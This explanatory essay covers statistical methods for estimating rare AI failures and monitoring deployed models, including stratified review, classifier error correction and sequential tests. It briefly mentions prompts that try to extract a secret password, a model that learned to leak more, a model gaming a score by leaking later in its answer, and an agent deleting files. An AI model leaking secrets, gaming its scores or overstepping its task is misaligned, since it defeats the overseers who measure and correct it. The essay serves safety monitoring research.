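Jones and colleagues claimed that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. The WildChat results don't refute this for Jones and colleagues' own test set, which Schwarzer and Niekum did not rerun because that would have meant releasing potentially dangerous material. In the original misuse experiment, a language model wrote all the queries about a topic from the same instruction, so the test and the deployment probably contained much the same kinds of query. Real users' prompts are more varied, so a sample of 44 is unlikely to represent every kind that matters.

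The claim is therefore best supported for a large test drawn from a narrow, stable source of queries, such as one automated attacker. A developer generally can't test a few dozen user prompts and predict the worst of millions. Nor can a developer assume that forecasts err on the safe side, because the average error was positive in some of Schwarzer and Niekum's tests and negative in others, sometimes for the same score.

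### Training a model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model trained to make its failures predictable could meet that objective by failing more often, since frequent failures are easy to predict. In an early version without a safeguard, the highest probability that the model would leak a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5, even as the forecasts improved. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment signal that would raise a risk score.

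Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in two main settings, which they designed so that a small test would usually miss a rare, risky kind of input. In the password game, a language model with 600 million parameters had instructions never to reveal a password, and the prompts were attempts to extract it. In the gridworld, a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. The table shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new passwords and new grids.

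| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Ordinary training to reduce risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | below 6 | 6 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, plus correction | about 75 | 52 |
| Ordinary training, plus correction | below 6 | 26 |

Squaring the errors makes the gains look larger, but the improvement in the password game is still large. The average squared error there fell from 3.08 to 0.07, so a typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of about 57 to about 1.8. In the gridworld, the new training had no advantage over ordinary training until Schwarzer and Niekum added the correction.

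The gains on real toxic prompts were smaller. The first models trained on these prompts gave mostly unusable replies, often just asterisks, so Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those results as evidence. With gentler training, the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 3.2 (about 1.8 for the typical error). The forecast improved on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

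None of this shows that the method would work on frontier models, the most capable systems available. The largest model that Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, and they scored language models only on the first word or word fragment of an answer. An agent that deletes files after 50 reasonable steps has no score that is as easy to calculate.

A larger model could also provide much more data without solving the main problem, because training needs examples of the rare kinds of input. The password game's training sets contained the same kind of optimized attack as its final test, but aimed at other passwords. The method can therefore make a model more predictable on kinds of input the developer has already collected, but it offers no assurance about a kind missing from both the training and test sets.

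Training against a score can also make the score misleading, for example if the model learns to leak the password later in its answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer answers from a 4-billion-parameter version of the model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. By the rule of three, the trained model's leak rate on such prompts could still be about one in 2,700, and possibly higher because many of the answers shared a prompt. This is good evidence that leaks became much less common, but it can't confirm the much smaller probabilities calculated from the first word.

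### Failures that importance sampling never draws

Importance sampling can similarly miss some kinds of output. In the earlier example with failures of types A and B, the estimate was usually half the true value because the proposal (the altered model that supplies the answers) almost never produced type B.

Training a proposal can make this worse. Yang and colleagues warn that training it to produce more failures can concentrate it on a few that are easy to find. They monitor the weights w with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of weights when they are all the same and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. This measure would not reveal the problem in the example, because the observed failures all had the same weight.

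Drawing a tenth of the answers from the real model gives some protection, because the mixture then produces each answer with at least a tenth of its real probability and no weight can exceed 10. But if the tester draws 10,000 answers, only 1,000 come from the real model. If a kind of failure never comes from the proposal and doesn't appear among those 1,000, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on its probability, because the other 9,000 answers could not have shown it.

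Importance sampling lets the tester build a second proposal distribution to search for a different kind of failure. Extrapolation doesn't allow this, because fitting a better line to the same test scores adds no new kinds of input. However, Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test.

### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A sample does contain some evidence about which share of future inputs it fails to represent. If nearly every kind of request in it appears many times, the next request will probably be of a familiar kind. If hundreds of kinds appear only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

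share of requests of unseen kinds ≈ kinds that appeared exactly once / requests in the sample

The estimate works because a request removed at random from a sample of n is like a new request arriving after the other n − 1. Its kind is absent from the others only if that kind appeared exactly once in the sample, so the chance that a new request is of an unseen kind is about the number of kinds that appeared once divided by n. For example, if 40 kinds appear once among 10,000 requests, about 0.4% of future requests will be of unseen kinds, or about 40,000 a day for a service that receives 10 million requests daily.

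The estimate differs between the two self-driving examples in the previous section. Both cars meet about 500 dangerous surprises in five million miles. If there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, only about three kinds will have occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.7 surprises of unseen kinds per million miles. With a million kinds, nearly every surprise will be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is about 100 per million miles, the same as the total rate at the start. Engineers could therefore use the estimate to tell whether fixing each surprise was working, even if they didn't know how many kinds exist.

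Before extrapolating from a set of test prompts, a tester could check how many are the only ones of their kind. If half are, the set probably omits kinds of prompts that make up about half of real use, and the forecast may be badly wrong.

The result depends on how reviewers define a kind. If they treat every slightly different wording as a separate kind, almost every request will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. If they put all medical questions in one group, they may overlook a dangerous subgroup. The estimate also assumes that future requests come from the same mix as the sample, so it doesn't account for attacks that someone invents later.

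Applying the estimate to kinds of failure doesn't help when the sample contains no failures. No kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero and the operator has to return to the rule of three. Even a positive estimate gives only the combined share of all unseen kinds, not what they are or how much harm they could do. If the possible losses have no limit, a tiny share can account for most of the average loss.

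Predicting how many new kinds will appear is harder still. Good and Toulmin extended the method in 1956. If f₁ kinds appeared once, f₂ twice and f₃ three times, the expected number of new kinds in another t × n requests is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

The estimate works well up to t = 1, where the new sample is as large as the first. Beyond that, the terms can grow rapidly. Suppose the counts are 40, 15 and 8 in a sample of 10,000, and the operator wants to predict a day with 10 million requests. Then t is 1,000, and the first three terms are 40,000, −15 million and 8 billion. Later refinements extend the range, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sample size, which is far short of the thousandfold increase needed here.

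## Can rare failures be found with limited human review?

A small team of reviewers can find many failures of the kinds a classifier already recognizes. Estimating how many failures the classifier misses is much harder, because the missed ones are scattered among a huge number of ordinary uses. Operators also have to repeat the check every day, and the usual statistical tests raise too many false alarms when repeated that often.

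### Ten thousand flags for 99 failures

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures. A classifier catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. It flags 99 failures and 9,999 others, 10,098 in total, so only one flagged conversation in 102 is a failure.

The classifier is still useful. Someone who reads 1,000 random flagged conversations will find about ten failures, whereas 1,000 random conversations from the whole service have a 90% chance of containing none. But reading every flagged conversation would take about 840 hours at five minutes each. Catching the last 1% of failures would hardly change that time. For half the flagged conversations to be real failures, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.01% of safe conversations.

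A second classifier, applied only to the flagged conversations, could get close to that. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave about 98 failures and 100 safe conversations flagged. But the two classifiers are likely to misclassify some of the same conversations, so the gain would be smaller.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing site that measures daily what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a language model that wrongly labels 0.1% of acceptable content will produce about as many false detections as real ones. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to reduce false detections.

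### Correcting the measured rate

An operator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them. If r is the share of failures it catches and f the share of safe conversations it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

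In the example, this is (1.0098% − 1%) / (99% − 1%), or 0.01%, which is correct. But the answer depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the operator believes f is 0.9%, the formula gives about 1,120 failures instead of 100, and if they believe it is 1.1%, the formula gives about −920.

Measuring f well enough is impractical. Checking 10,000 safe conversations gives a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, equivalent to about 1,000 failures. Reducing that to ten failures would take about 100 million checks. The correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, meaning the classifier is little better than guessing, because it divides by r − f (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). In the example, r − f is 0.98, so the difficulty comes entirely from the rarity of the failures.

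Correcting for classifier errors works well when failures are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that caught 82.5% of flawed add-ons and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the others. The classifier flagged 26.1% of all add-ons, and the corrected rate was 26.5%, because the missed flaws and false alarms almost cancelled out. If only 100 in a million add-ons were flawed, the same classifier would produce about 58,000 false alarms.

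Researchers handle the instability in different ways. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge model that flags too much. Its main result is the uncorrected rate, and it reports the corrected rate only to check how much the judge's errors matter. Pinterest also normally reports the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. That rule makes sense for moderately rare violations, but when violations are very rare, it requires the correction in the cases where the correction is least reliable.

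*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) found a better solution while searching police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. Only about one report in a thousand describes such harm, so the study applied the correction only to reports that an earlier screening stage had picked out. About 78% of those were real cases, and the correction works well at that rate. However, it can't recover cases that the screening missed.

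Misses matter most when the monitor reports no defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in agents that carry out transactions for customers. In one batch it reported no defects, which left the formula nothing to correct. The paper concludes that a reported rate near zero gives no information about the true rate. This is right if the judge always catches some patterns and never catches others. It is too strong if the judge has a 20% chance of catching each defect, because no flags in n conversations would then give an upper limit of about 15/n, five times the limit from the rule of three.

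### One missed failure that counts as 990

Reviewers can measure misses by reading some conversations that the classifier didn't flag. This is *stratified* review, in which the operator divides the conversations into groups, or strata, and samples each separately. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 of the 10,098 flagged conversations and 1,000 of the 989,902 unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation they read then counts as about 10, and each unflagged one as about 990. These weights make the estimate right on average, as in importance sampling from a model.

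Reviewers will typically find about ten failures among the flagged conversations, which gives an estimate of about 100 in total. The classifier missed one failure, which has about a one-in-990 chance of being in the sample. If it is, the estimate rises to about 1,090.

Even so, stratified review is far more accurate than *uniform* review, in which every conversation has the same chance of selection. With 2,000 reviews, the typical error is about 43 failures for stratified review and about 224 for uniform review. Using the flags only to adjust the results of a uniform sample afterwards hardly helps. One such method, *prediction-powered inference*, adjusts the failure rate that reviewers found by comparing how often the classifier flags their sample with how often it flags all conversations. In this example, it would reduce the typical error only from 224 to about 223, because nearly all the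 flags are false.

Stratified review loses its advantage if the classifier misses a whole kind of failure. If there were 1,000 more failures of a kind it never flags, stratified review would have a typical error of about 990, compared with about 740 for uniform review, because half of the stratified reviews go to a small group that contains few of the failures.

In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) of Amazon sampled from strata, favouring uncertain predictions within each stratum. They compared this combined method with simpler designs on six datasets. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of that of uniform sampling. On breast-cancer data, favouring uncertain predictions without strata was slightly worse than uniform sampling, while the combined method was 1.65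 times as efficient. On another digits dataset, however, the combined method was less efficient than the version without strata. The models' error rates ranged from 0.44% to 19%, so even the lowest was 44 times the failure rate in the example.

### What happens if the operator clips the weight

Clipping seems a natural way to steady an estimate that occasionally jumps from 100 to 1,090. The table shows the effect of capping every weight at 50. The figures after the ± signs are the typical variation between samples.

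| Failures the classifier misses | True total | Estimate with full weights | Estimate with weights capped at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 ± 43 | 99 ± 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,099 | 1,099 ± 990 | 150 ± 58 |

The cap steadies the estimate in both cases, but in the second it also leaves more than 85% of the failures out of the estimate. Reviewers in the second case have a 64% chance of finding at least one missed failure. With full weights, finding one raises the estimate to about 1,090, close to the truth. The cap removes 95% of that failure's extreme weight, which is the evidence that the classifier misses failures, so the estimate rises only to about 150. An operator could easily take that for ordinary variation.

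The find may be a reviewer's mistake, which is a possible argument for clipping. If reviewers wrongly call one safe conversation in 1,000 a failure, there is a 63% chance of at least one such mistake among the 1,000 unflagged conversations, and it would also count as 990 failures. But checking a single conversation again takes less effort and is more informative than capping its weight.

Pinterest's system similarly favours content that an existing safety model rates as risky, which puts 6 to 11 times as many violations into a sample of the same size. It then reweights the results. Every item has some chance of selection, so a low risk score can't exclude one completely. When an alert goes off, the system labels the same items again and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to an expert before anyone accepts the change as real.

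Dobi and colleagues show that sampling can favour risky items too strongly. In a simulation with violations in about 0.5% of views, sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score filled a fifth of the sample with violations, but made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. This happened because a few low-scoring items had such large weights that they dominated every estimate.

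### More review, more strata or two separate figures

Reviewing more unflagged conversations reduces the weights without biasing the estimate. With 10,000 unflagged reviews, each reviewed conversation represents 99 unflagged ones. If the classifier misses 1,000 failures, reviewers will find about ten of them, and the typical error in the estimated number of missed failures falls from about 990 to 315, but this takes 9,000 more reviews.

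With a fixed budget, the best split depends on what the operator is trying to find out. When failures are rare in both groups, the number of reviews in each should be proportional to the square root of the product of the group's size and its number of failures. In the example, if the classifier misses only one failure, these square roots are about 1,000 for the flagged group and 995 for the unflagged group, so the reviews should be split almost equally. If it misses 1,000, 97% of the reviews should go to unflagged conversations. An operator who trusts the classifier will therefore tend to choose a split that is poor at revealing its weaknesses.

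More strata help if the missed failures have something in common. Suppose the operator puts the 40,000 unflagged conversations with the highest risk scores in a separate group and uses half of the 1,000 reviews of unflagged conversations on that group. If it contains 900 of the 1,000 missed failures, the typical error falls to about 510. But if the missed failures are spread evenly across the unflagged conversations, the error rises to about 1,350, because each reviewed conversation in the remaining group represents 1,900.

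Using strata may save little human review when a language model helps with every rating and failures aren't rare. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) estimates that giving different strata different shares of human review reduces the total review needed by up to 12.9%. The saving is greatest when the model predicts people's ratings well in one stratum and badly in another.

The operator can also report separate estimates for flagged and unflagged conversations. If reviewers find ten failures in a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations and none in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones, the flagged group probably contains between about 50 and 185 failures, while the unflagged group could contain up to about 3,000. A single estimate of 100 would not show how uncertain the count is for the unflagged group.

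### Why daily checks raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time an operator runs it. An operator who runs it on new data every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days and can expect about 18 in a year. If the operator instead adds each day's data to the earlier data and tests the total, the chance of at least one false alarm grows more slowly, but it still reaches about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and approaches 100% with enough checks.

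A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each moment, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An operator can therefore check it as often as they like and stop at any time. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* compares these sequences with ordinary 95% intervals in simulations with 800 heavy-tailed readings. The ordinary intervals soon missed the true mean at least once in more than 5% of runs, while the confidence sequences did so in at most 5%. The best sequence was only slightly wider than the ordinary interval.

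*Sequential tests* rest on the same mathematics, which is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is τ. The monitor starts with a fund of 1 and multiplies it after each review by

1 + λ(L − τ)

where L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is at or below τ, the fund can't grow on average. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then says that the chance of it *ever* reaching 20 is at most 5%. The monitor can raise an alarm at 20, however many times it checks.

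With a failure-rate limit of τ = 1% and λ = 4, each failure multiplies the fund by about 5 and each safe use reduces it by 4%. If the true failure rate is 5%, the alarm comes after about 90 reviews on average. If the limit is one in 10,000 and the true rate is five in 10,000, it comes after about 9,000. Sequential tests control false alarms, but they don't greatly reduce the number of reviews needed to detect rare failures.

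A long safe period shrinks the fund, which would delay the alarm if the system later became worse. The monitor can avoid this delay by resetting the fund to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A false alarm will then eventually occur, but an alarm level of 10,000 guarantees that this takes at least 10,000 reviews on average. With τ = 1%, detecting a rise to 5% would take about 215 reviews.

The use of sequential methods may lag behind the theory. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends them for monitoring systems whose results arrive late, but uses ordinary thresholds in its own evaluation. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies sequential tests to software that follows objects through video, where data arrive one reading at a time.

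### Heavy-tailed readings

Losses, delays and review weights can take extreme values, unlike a count of failures, where each use adds either 0 or 1. Catoni-style confidence sequences handle extreme values by limiting their influence. They usually require a known upper bound on the variance. A version for infinite variance instead requires a known bound on a lower-order moment, and its intervals narrow more slowly. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) also develops sequences for this case.

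An operator who only wants to know when losses have become too high needs only a lower limit on the average loss. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) provides one for the running average of non-negative readings whose mean is bounded. It also works with unbounded importance weights. The monitor can raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the acceptable loss, but a low limit doesn't show that the system is safe.

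Clipping can also protect a sequential test from bad data. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) clips the size of the bets so that the false-alarm guarantee survives small departures from the assumed distribution, such as a small share of corrupt readings. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) uses robust means and medians for a similar purpose. Both methods suit an operator looking for a lasting change rather than a single disastrous loss.

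### When human labels are scarce

Sequential tests usually depend on knowing which uses failed. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for human labels by adding many labels from another model and using the human ones to correct that model's bias. They tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 questions that only the other model had labelled.

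Zhang and colleagues introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the acceptable limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, a modest gain over a monitor that used only the true labels, which raised one at about step 530. More accurate labelling models gave earlier alarms, and false alarms stayed below the target rate. However, the test used wrong answers to exam questions, which are far more common than the failures discussed here.

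The method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of normal behaviour delays the alarm. If the error rate rises by twice the permitted increase after a year of normal behaviour, the average won't cross the limit for another year. An operator would have to restart the average regularly to limit this delay.

Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, considers when to ask for labels. If reviewers label one use in every 100, a change that happens just after a label goes unseen for the next 99 uses. Cao proves that no schedule based only on past labels can avoid such a wait in the worst case if it must stay within its budget while the system is safe and limit early false alarms. A monitor can also watch the inputs without using up the label budget and ask for many more labels when the inputs change, but only the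 labels can set off the alarm.

Cao's example shows why a change in inputs shouldn't trigger an alarm by itself. A model trained to predict incomes in California met similar input shifts in South Dakota and Washington, DC, but its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. If the monitor requests labels when inputs shift, a harmless shift can make it request nearly every label, which may exhaust the reviewers. Failures can also increase without any change in the inputs, so Cao's combined method reserves part of the labeling budget for routine checks.

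Some cases never get a useful label. Practitioners interviewed by Leest and colleagues described systems whose actions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. For example, if a chatbot blocks a risky conversation, nobody can tell whether it would have led to harm.

### Alarms at Meta

Meta's checks on software updates provide good evidence on alarms at a large scale. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change as it reaches the company's servers. The system compares measurements such as error rates and processor use on updated machines with those on unchanged ones, and a failed check normally reverses or pauses the update. Comparing the two groups at the same moment prevents many false alarms caused by daily and weekly changes in traffic.

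False alarms were the main burden of running the system. They occurred when thresholds were too tight, when groups of machines were too small to give stable readings, and when checks failed because of faults in other teams' services. Engineers stopped investigating checks that often failed without a real problem. Checks that had once worked well also became outdated as the services changed.

Meta began to estimate how often each check was right and showed the results to that check's owner. Engineers could also test a new threshold on 30 days of past data before using it. Most engineers never changed the default checks, so improving the defaults helped more overall than helping individual teams write better checks. Over a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%.

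Two senior engineers reviewed 500 randomly chosen failures and found the reported rate was 0.5% too low. KL and colleagues don't define the rate, but the engineers' review suggests that it is the share of failed checks that were false alarms. If so, the 500 cases contained only about 14 or 16 false alarms, and the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to confirm a large improvement.

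The engineers reviewed only failed checks, so the 500 cases can't show how many harmful updates passed. This is like reading only flagged conversations. KL and colleagues warn that a check loose enough never to fail catches nothing, but they give no figures for missed faults before and after the improvement. Some of the fall in false alarms could therefore have come from looser checks that missed more faults.

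### The cost of logging and reviewing agents

AI agents are hard to monitor even before human review begins. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use becomes impractical at a business such as a bank. The records may also be spread across several companies that don't share them. Reviewers then need specialist knowledge to decide whether an agent made a defensible judgement about, say, a loan applicant. In a survey that Leest and colleagues cite, 77% of respondents had either no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves.

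Checking in two stages greatly reduces the computation needed for automated monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation for its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one on the small share it flagged. Labeling with a language model cost Pinterest about 95% less than human review. But a failure that the first stage misses never reaches the second, so the operator still needs people to read some of the traffic that passed.

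Srikumar and Nguyen recommend spending more on monitoring agents that can do serious harm, such as those that check loan applications, than on agents that summarize meetings. This makes sense when the budget is limited, and it applies to human review as well as logging. An operator who reads 1,000 unflagged conversations from a service with a million can easily miss 1,000 failures. If only 20,000 of those conversations could lead to serious harm, and the operator read 1,000 unflagged ones from that group instead, each would represent about 20 conversations.
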